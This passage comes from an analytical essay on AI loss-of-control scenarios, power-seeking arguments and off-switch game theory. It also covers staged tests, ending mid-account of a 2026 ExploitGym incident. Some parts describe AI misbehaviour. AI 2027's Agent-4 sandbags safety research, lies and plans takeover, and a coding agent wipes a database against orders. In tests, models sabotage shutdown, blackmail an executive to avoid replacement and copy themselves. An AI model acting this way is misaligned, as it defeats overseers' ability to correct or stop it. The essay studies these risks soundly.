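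The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up AI research. In 2027 its systems take over the coding and then most of the research. Chinese spies steal one of the models, and the race with China becomes the usual argument against delay. The newest system, Agent-4, reasons in a form people can't read, so OpenBrain relies on an older and weaker model to watch it. Researchers then notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Somebody leaks the researchers' memo about this to the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the system.

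In one ending, the company keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's, and the successor wins the trust of the government and the armed forces. The American and Chinese systems negotiate a treaty and jointly build a new AI. In 2030, once robots can run the economy, the new AI kills humanity with biological weapons. It does so because people are in its way, not out of a grievance like that of Čapek's robots.

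In the other ending, the committee slows down. The company stops Agent-4's copies from sharing their hidden memory, questions them separately and catches them lying. It shuts the system down and builds new models that reason in readable English. People survive and become very rich, but a small committee controls the most powerful technology in history, and China's system turns out to be misaligned too.

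The same machine resists its overseers in both branches, which differ in whether people act on ambiguous evidence while they still can. The story is good at showing how this might go wrong one reasonable-looking step at a time, which a score on a five-point scale can't do. But a single storyline can't show how much depends on its starting assumptions. Agent-4 becomes misaligned in every branch because the authors think training of that kind would probably produce this result. The detail may also make readers think the whole sequence is more likely than it is.

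Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explain in their notes to the scenario that the year in the title is something like their mode for human-level AI, the single most likely date, and that their median was somewhat later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less has 2027 as the mode, but may still think the event is much more likely to come later.

Unlike the government scenarios, AI 2027 includes predictions that people can check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, compares the predictions for 2025 with what happened. It found that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, would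 rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project averaged over categories because seven of its 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Taken individually, the predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The original graph of coding ability also contained an error. AI systems progressed at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that readers saw, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve that the underlying model produced at the corrected setting. These choices seem defensible, but the forecasters made them when scoring their own predictions.

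If the world keeps moving at 65% of the scenario's speed, events the scenario sets in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen about 32 months after publication (21 / 0.65), in December 2027. By the same calculation, events set at the end of 2027 would happen in the middle of 2029. The group expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and after adjusting for this it puts the passage from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

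These grades concern speed and money much more than control. The prediction closest to misbehaviour is that deployed systems would cause no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The group lists a possible counterexample from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but isn't sure it counts because users had partly provoked it. The revolt depends on the claims that, in 2027, training produces a system that hides its goals and a company sees the signs but carries on. Accurate predictions about revenue in 2025 are only weak evidence for those claims.

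### The crisis as a game

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises begin with a crisis caused by very advanced AI and leave out how control was lost. Players must decide what the United States should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person, although there is no agreed definition. RAND has run hundreds of simulations on this subject, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

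One exercise in the series is explicitly about a revolt. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of this exercise, the first in spring 2025. The 50 participants were 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations. They played members of the National Security Council, which advises the president, in a near future with the same politics and vulnerabilities as today.

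The game has two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

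The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. Because a government can't easily do both, a wrong guess in the first week could make the right response impossible in the second. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to Beijing to be in place before such a crisis.

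Players in every run doubted that the government could shut down robots, vehicles and control systems on a large scale. They did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, how to coordinate a shutdown with the companies that make and run the machines, or how a shutdown would work on machines that were already compromised. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, while others worried about security and civil rights. Proposals for fighting back ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. In two runs, players argued about whether to encourage civilians to smash dangerous machines and did not reach agreement.

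This is the most useful result in the report for anyone who treats a stop button as the last line of oversight. It comes from people with relevant experience, recurred in all four runs, and doesn't depend on the attacker being an AI. Smith and colleagues list several steps that players considered worthwhile whoever was behind the attack, such as better defences for critical infrastructure and plans for neutralising dangerous drones and vehicles.

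As with other tabletop exercises, the results give no evidence about whether the crisis could happen. Oversight has already failed when the game opens, so players cannot prevent the revolt or decide that it is implausible. The scenario doesn't explain how the agents escaped control or why nobody caught them earlier. The designers acknowledge that it is unclear how loss of control might come about, and say they emphasised it because the damage could be so large.

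Other exercises use the same format with a different crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants on the misuse of AI to create biological threats. The crisis starts with the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to design, rather than with a machine revolt. Players' assumptions still affect what they recommend. In Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response than the others.

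### Other people's scenarios, with prices

*The Loss of Control Playbook* catalogues scenarios of lost control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had found no common definition of loss of control, so they examined how 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies describe it. They counted a passage as a scenario if it told in detail how events led to loss of control, or argued in detail how an AI system could cause it. They kept the 40 scenarios that also fit at least one of four official or expert definitions of the term.

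They then kept only the 12 scenarios whose outcomes were specific enough to price: four cases of human extinction, two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, and one each of war, cyberattack, economic disruption and mass manipulation. For half of these, they found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar event. For the rest, they made rough calculations.

Stix and colleagues wanted to place each scenario by its severity, meaning how many people it harms and how badly, and by its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used economic loss to measure both, on a logarithmic scale that runs from 0 for a loss of one dollar to 100 for $550 trillion:

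score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this scale a loss of $30 billion scores 71. Two boundaries divide the scale into three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* covers events that cost less than about $1.4 billion and are fairly easy to contain. A 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and the Playbook adjusts that threshold for inflation to reach its figure. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

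The degrees are useful in conversation because they stop people from using one phrase for both a chatbot that cheats on a test and human extinction. But they follow from the 12 scenarios less closely than the graph suggests. The least damaging scenario costs $30 billion, so the category of deviation is empty. An incident that the Playbook mentions elsewhere, in which a coding system wiped a production database after being told not to change anything, would presumably belong there. The upper limit of the middle category is almost 400,000 times its lower limit, so it includes both a bad hurricane's worth of damage and a world war.

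The persistence figures are a bigger problem. Stix and colleagues found persistence hard to price separately, so they gave each scenario the same figure for persistence as for severity. All the points therefore lie on a diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information. A trading system that loses $50 billion in one afternoon before an engineer unplugs it would occupy the same point as one that costs $5 billion a year for ten years because nobody can get it out of the banks, even though people have really lost control only in the second case.

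The requirement to put a price on each scenario also affects which ones are included. The Playbook acknowledges that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is so easy to estimate, since everything is lost. It excludes human disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their influence over events, because the outcome is too uncertain. The catalogue therefore leaves out most forms of gradual dependence, for reasons unrelated to how likely or how harmful they are.

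Stix and colleagues don't estimate how likely each scenario is, but they argue that companies and governments will probably keep giving more capable systems wider access, until a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction would be enough to cause loss of control. After that, they think society would be highly unlikely to avoid the threat forever. The 12 scenarios aren't evidence for or against this argument. They recommend cutting a system's access and permissions back to what its task requires. An operator who followed this advice would ask why the grid controller described earlier could reach a backup server.

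### Where the revolt gets in

Some long-range foresight studies hardly mention a revolt. Charles Weir of Lancaster University and four colleagues ran a Delphi study with 12 experts on the future of connected technology, published in IEEE Computer in 2024 as *Interlinked Computing in 2040*. The panel expected competition between states and between large companies to push developers to cut corners on AI safety. It also expected false content to become harder to recognise, and accidents to become harder to tell apart from crimes because systems would be so complex and decentralised.

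Take-Off and AI 2027 both begin with corner-cutting under competitive pressure. The Lancaster panel foresaw this too, but not how those scenarios end. The difference in method probably explains part of this. A Delphi study reports the views a panel shares, so a fear held by only one or two of 12 members can easily drop out. The designers of the scenario sets and games, by contrast, deliberately look for extreme cases.

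| Exercise | How far it looks | Does a system resist people? | What largely settled this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | In two of five futures | Control was one of the factors |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 2030 | No | Only capability varied |
| AI 2027 | 2030 | In both endings | The authors' view of how training works |
| Smith and colleagues | 12 to 18 months | In every run | The designers wrote it in |
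| Stix and colleagues | No fixed date | Not necessarily | The definitions and the need for a price |
| Lancaster Delphi | 2040 | Not prominently | A broad question and a search for agreement |

In this small group, the exercise with the shortest horizon has a revolt in every run and the one that looks furthest ahead barely has one, even though a longer horizon allows more time for capable machines to arrive. RAND could set its insurgency a year or so ahead because a game only requires players to suspend disbelief for two hours. A panel cannot rely on suspended disbelief when it has to say what it expects in 2040.

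The end date matters more for how a scenario turns out. The Government Office for Science's Transformation Economy scenario looks safe in 2030, but in its outlook to 2040, people become increasingly disempowered as AI takes over more key decisions, even if the systems remain secure. If the office had ended its scenarios in 2035, it might have presented the same storyline as a future of lost control.

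Participants influence the results most when they can choose the subject. Kokotajlo and his co-authors could choose theirs, and they already worried about misaligned AI. Weir's field is software security, which may be why accidents and crimes feature in the Lancaster results. The OECD's interviewees and RAND's players had much less freedom because the organisers chose the topics beforehand. In those two exercises, changing the questions would probably have changed the results more than changing the people.

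The exercises also influence one another, so they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence for a revolt. The Playbook's graph includes "Kokotajlo (2025)", which is presumably AI 2027. Take-Off shares many elements with AI 2027, including automated research, a race with China, sabotage and a leaked memo, although the resemblance doesn't prove that one team borrowed from the other.

Gradual dependence is harder to include in any of these exercises because it has no moment of crisis around which to build a two-hour game and is difficult to price. One simple remedy is to list it separately. The Canadian report *AI National Security Scenarios* lists "gradual human displacement in decision making" as one risk and loss of control to a rogue superintelligence as another.

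## Why would a machine resist oversight, and why might it not?

RAND's game and AI 2027 both depict machines that resist people, but neither shows that a real machine would. The argument for expecting resistance has five steps. First, people build capable systems that pursue goals. Second, some of those goals differ from what the builders intended. Third, staying in operation and gaining resources help with most goals, including unintended ones, so the system has a reason to avoid correction. Fourth, the system is able to act on that reason. Fifth, people fail to correct it in time. The conclusion can't be more probable than the least probable step.

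The most detailed version comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the American foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that accurately represents what they would gain from power over people. The argument doesn't apply to a chess program, which plans very well but models only the board.

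### Capable planners with the wrong goal

Perhaps nobody needs such systems, because collections of narrow programs might do most of the work without any single program planning across the whole world. Carlsmith puts the chance that this objection, or something like it, is right at one in five. The objection is weaker now that developers sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, but an agent that can plan a software project may still understand poorly what it would gain from power.

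Carlsmith describes two ways for a goal to go wrong. In the first, which Wiener illustrated with his bottle factory, developers reward something that usually goes along with what they want, and the system finds a way to get the reward without doing what they want. In one experiment, developers trained a program to finish a boat race by rewarding it for hitting green blocks on the course, but it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In another, people rated a robot hand on how well it grasped an object, and the hand learned to move so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

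The second can happen even if the reward is exactly right. Suppose developers train a system to leave mazes, and every exit in training has a green arrow beside it. The system may learn to look for exits or to look for green arrows, and its training scores will be the same either way. The difference appears only when somebody puts the arrow elsewhere. Similarly, natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, but humans evolved to want sex and status, and many use contraception.

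In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that such examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a great deal about what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, and it refused on the grounds that the aim was to save lives.

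Carlsmith had already answered a version of this. He expects capable systems to understand human wishes, since understanding people is useful for almost everything. The difficulty is making a system pursue those wishes for their own sake. A confidence trickster, for example, understands honesty but doesn't practise it. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is also limited evidence about what an agent would do over weeks of work. Still, Thorstad's test counts against the crudest stories, in which a brilliant machine takes an instruction too literally.

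Thorstad is also right that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned, but not in a way that should worry anyone. He argues that a system would cause a catastrophe only if it cared far too little about people losing power, or valued something else so much that enough of it would outweigh that loss. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction. If a grid controller sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms, the fault may do serious harm, but the controller isn't trying to gain or keep power.

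### Why most goals favour staying switched on

The argument that a wrong goal leads to resistance goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He expected almost all such systems to protect themselves from harm, protect their goals from modification, and acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea, arguing that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims because these raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

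If engineers switch off the grid controller from the first section, it can no longer prevent outages, so staying on is useful for its goal. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If engineers give the controller a different goal, it will pursue that one instead, which looks like a loss by the standard of its present goal. More computing power would improve its forecasts, and control over more batteries would give it more ways to prevent outages. None of this requires the controller to value its own existence.

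Carlsmith cites a small example from OpenAI. Researchers trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders nevertheless learned to seize the ramps and lock them away, which was useful because it kept the seekers from using them. This happened in a simple simulation, though, and nobody had tried to discourage the behavior.

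The best-known objection is that all this projects human ambition onto machines. In a 2015 answer that Shermer (2017) quotes, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that AI dystopias impose "a parochial alpha-male psychology" on the concept of intelligence. In a later passage in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and goals as separate from intelligence itself. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an urge to dominate.

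This argument is a good answer to *R.U.R.* and to most films, but it largely fails to address Omohundro and Bostrom. They agree that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, but argue that control over its situation would help with nearly all of them, whether or not its ancestors had to compete for mates. Pinker also observes that plenty of intelligent people, notably women, show no wish to conquer anything. Carlsmith replies that this depends heavily on how much they would have to give up to gain power. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque.

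A better version of the objection, which Carlsmith takes seriously, is that evolution never tried to produce humans without ambition, while developers can train systems specifically not to seek power. If such training works across the situations a system will meet, the tendency is real but people can counteract it, as Omohundro's definition allows. Carlsmith worries that the system would have to plan with an accurate model of the world yet consistently pass over plans that the model shows to be effective. He calls this "a delicate dance" but doesn't claim it is impossible.

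### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and four colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They define power as the ability to collect reward in the future, averaged over the reward functions the agent might have:

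Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward from state s onwards if the agent acts as well as possible. Subtracting R(s), the reward for being in s now, leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In a toy example, a machine can either shut down permanently or enter a room where it can settle in any of three states, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on shutdown in six of these and on a state in the room in the other 18, so staying on is the best choice in three quarters of the assignments. If the room has 99 states, the share is 99%.

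The theorems generalise this count. If one state offers all the options of another, up to a relabelling, then it has at least as much power under most rearrangements of the rewards. If the agent also can't reach the same places by some other first move, then moving towards the larger set of options is optimal at least as often as moving towards the smaller one. The second theorem therefore doesn't cover a machine that can step aside and come back to the same choice later.

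A move that leads to more power is not always more likely to be the best one. An appendix by Turner and colleagues gives a case in which one move leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is no more likely to be optimal. Similarly, a motorway junction gives access to many destinations, but most people who live next to their office have no reason to detour to it on the way to work.

The original results concern agents that act optimally, which trained systems don't. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends them to a wide range of procedures whose choice of outcome changes when somebody changes their target, including any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that learned behaviour in real systems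 will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function *insofar as* it optimises the reward it was trained on. A system that was trained to leave mazes but learned to follow green arrows doesn't meet that condition.

The deeper problem is that the number of reward functions that would produce a behavior doesn't establish how likely that behavior is. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more rearrangements that would make him a criminal. None of this makes him more likely to commit a crime, because he didn't acquire his values at random. Developers don't choose rewards at random either, although they have less control over the result than they would like.

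Thorstad also proposes a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states where the machine counts sheep and can never leave. By the logic of the theorems, most reward functions would then favour Dreamland. Either the problem has an absurdly easy solution, or a sensible machine would regard all those states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but it also undermines the original count. In the toy case above, describing the room as one state instead of three would raise the share of assignments that favour shutdown from a quarter to a half, even though the machine and its choices would be exactly the same.

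The theorems refute Pinker and LeCun on one point by showing that a machine can prefer to stay on without any evolutionary history. In an environment with the right structure, most goals chosen at random would favour staying on. The theorems don't show how often training produces such goals, or what a machine would do to people to stay on. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources to the detriment of others, but they present this as an extrapolation from their results.

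### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that often appear as one:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue it.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

He doesn't dispute the first claim, but thinks the arguments above fail to establish the last one. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce a machine's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

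The bank example shows that wanting money doesn't make someone a robber, but it works because Thorstad has scruples. Whether a machine would have scruples that hold under pressure is again the question of alignment. Carlsmith makes his claim only about systems that already plan in pursuit of problematic goals, and he calls it empirical, so exceptions are possible in principle. The two therefore disagree less about logic than about how reliably training instils restraint. On this, Thorstad's optimism about "moral learning" and Carlsmith's doubts both go well beyond the evidence they present.

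Thorstad's criticism concerns existential catastrophe, but a revolt can fall far short of that. The grid controller that hides its reserve and copies itself to a backup server satisfies his second claim but comes nowhere near satisfying the third. In the scenarios that governments prepare for, behaviour that satisfies only the second claim would already be bad enough.

### A reason to leave the switch alone

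*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game between a robot and a human to study what kind of machine would have a reason not to resist a shutdown. The robot is considering an action. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

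Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows whether the action is good or bad and chooses sensibly, she allows it only when it is good, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by letting her control the switch, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

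In general, the incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the value of the action to the human, and π(U) is the probability that she allows it. If the human is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

As the robot becomes more certain, its incentive to defer shrinks. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20, and only the robot's confidence changes. The last column shows how often the human can make the wrong decision before deferring stops being worthwhile, assuming she is wrong equally often in both cases.

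| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Gain from waiting | Gain is gone at an error rate of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

If the human errs 10% of the time, the robot with 60% confidence still gains 4.6 by waiting, but the robot with 99% confidence would lose about 0.8, so it acts without asking. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and does better by bypassing any human who ever makes a mistake. When waiting no longer helps, the robot with 60% confidence switches itself off, because acting has a negative expected value. In the other rows, the robot acts.

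A machine is sometimes right to go ahead when a human tries to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a machine that wrongly judges its engineers to be as unreliable as toddlers would reason the same way, as would one that expects them to choose badly because it knows something they can't see.

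For a less artificial model of error, they assume that the human makes more mistakes when little is at stake, and that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decisions respond to the true stakes (π′ is the slope of π). The second is the loss from being overruled for no good reason, where C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes these assumptions about the shape of beliefs and errors, which it describes as typically unrealistic, and shows that the robot's choice then depends on just five statistics.

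A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Its uncertainty may not last, either. A machine that keeps learning about its users would tend to move down the table, towards the rows where it has little reason to wait. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

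The game's most important assumption is that the robot already has the human's good as its goal. The grid controller has a fixed goal instead, so an engineer pressing the switch gives it no more information about what to pursue than a lightning strike would. In the first example, if the switch is pressed at random half the time, waiting is worth −1, halfway between the values of acting and switching off, so it is never the best choice. The game therefore offers a promising design for systems that people have already largely aligned, but it doesn't show that a misaligned system would leave its switch alone.

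### Controlling a system that outperforms its overseers

A system with a motive to resist still needs the means. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can control a system without matching its intelligence. They distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what it is in a position to do. The blogger dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that those who worry about superintelligence think greater capability leads more or less inevitably to greater power, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation can prevent this.

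Their list of controls includes audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and "least privilege", the tight limits on permissions that Stix and colleagues also recommend. A bank's time lock is much stupider than a good safecracker, but it still doesn't open before nine. (A capable system might find a flaw in its restrictions, but then engineers have a specific flaw to look for.)

*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". Carlsmith's report gives a more specific reason for doubt, which is that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Ordinary safety engineering deals with faults that don't look for gaps in the barriers, but a capable planner with the wrong goal might look for them. It might also persuade, pay or threaten the people who control its access. An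 agent is also usually more profitable with more permissions, so its owner has a reason to remove the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

The argument that being outsmarted is not the same as being overpowered seems right. It is strongest where a barrier is physical or simple enough to check completely, and where somebody has an interest in keeping it in place. It is weaker for an agent that writes its owner's software and can use the internet. The real incidents in the next section give some idea of how well such barriers have held.

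People might also correct the problem after it appears. Carlsmith expects smaller failures first, such as systems that steal money or seize some infrastructure, and thinks these could lead to recalls, new laws or even global bans. Accidents made several countries cut back on nuclear power, and people have so far refrained from cloning humans despite incentives to do so. He therefore doesn't think that machines seeking power would necessarily succeed.

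But correction takes time, and AI systems that speed up AI research could leave less of it. A system may behave well for years after its release because open resistance isn't yet worth the risk. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition for this that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can look for this knowledge. Competition increases the danger if the safer method costs more or produces a weaker system.

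### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith put numbers on his version of the argument, which has six premises. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
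| Some misaligned ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022, a year after making the report public, Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

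These probabilities are one person's judgements, and small changes to them can change the result substantially. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives just under 2%. With his own low and high values, Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

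Multiplying the premises' probabilities can make the risk look too small. People tend to avoid assigning very high probabilities, so each extra premise lowers the product, whether or not it adds a real obstacle. They may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In a world where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, many of today's reasons for confidence would have failed, and 40% for the next premise might be too low. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if somebody built such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore describes the product as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two.

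A short argument can also make the risk look too large, because it may hide requirements that would each lower the total if spelled out. Carlsmith mentions that most people he discusses the subject with are worried about it, and that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong. His three-premise version (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20) again gives about 5%, but this is weak support because he chose the numbers to be consistent with each other.

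The product is more useful for showing where people disagree than for measuring the risk. Someone who accepts Thorstad's view of language models might reduce the third premise from 40% to 10%, which lowers the product to 1.3%. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary controls would lower the fourth and fifth instead. A reader who regards the first two premises as settled and keeps the other estimates gets about 10%.

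## Have real systems acted outside human oversight?

By late 2026, parts of Carlsmith's argument could be compared with things AI systems had done. The evidence bears on three questions: whether systems can defeat oversight, whether they tend to try, and whether people regained control when they did. A model that copies itself on request has shown an ability but no inclination. An agent that breaks into a company's servers without permission has shown some of both, but it may still stop as soon as somebody ends its run.

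### What researchers provoked in staged tests

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model needs to copy itself across the internet, such as renting computers and obtaining money. In 15 of the 20 task families, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. It struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. By the end of the year AISI put the success rate of leading models on self-replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023. Researchers had instructed the models to attempt these tasks, so the scores measure only ability and not whether a model would try to copy itself unprompted.

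Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested whether AI models would resist being shut down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), its researchers gave models easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. In the first published runs, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown 79 times out of 100 when it had no instructions on how to treat it, and 7 times out of 100 when it was told to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model was unsure which instruction mattered more. They told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried more models and more wordings. Some models still interfered despite explicit instructions not to, in some conditions as often as 97% of the time, but the rate depended heavily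 on the wording and position of the instruction.

Anthropic tested whether models would do harm when their goals conflicted with a company's. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers access to an invented company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. If models behave better when they think they are being tested, tests will tend to underestimate how often they do harm in real use.

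In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI objected to much of this research, comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to be forming sentences until Herbert Terrace, who led the project, studied the recordings and saw that Nim was mostly copying his trainers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming AI likewise relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear hypothesis, and too readily attributes beliefs and desires to models. They don't deny the risk, but they want better experiments.

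The criticism fits the first shutdown tests quite well, since one extra sentence in the instructions removed the effect. Palisade partly answered it in a later paper by varying the wording systematically. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their scenario was artificial and that they knew of no such case in real use, but defended it as a way of finding failures before they happen. That defence is fair, because a single case of blackmail shows that a model can do it. But the scenario was built to produce blackmail, so its 96% rate is almost no help in estimating how often it would happen in an office. Neither reply could settle whether models would do anything similar when nobody was trying to provoke them.

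### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities.

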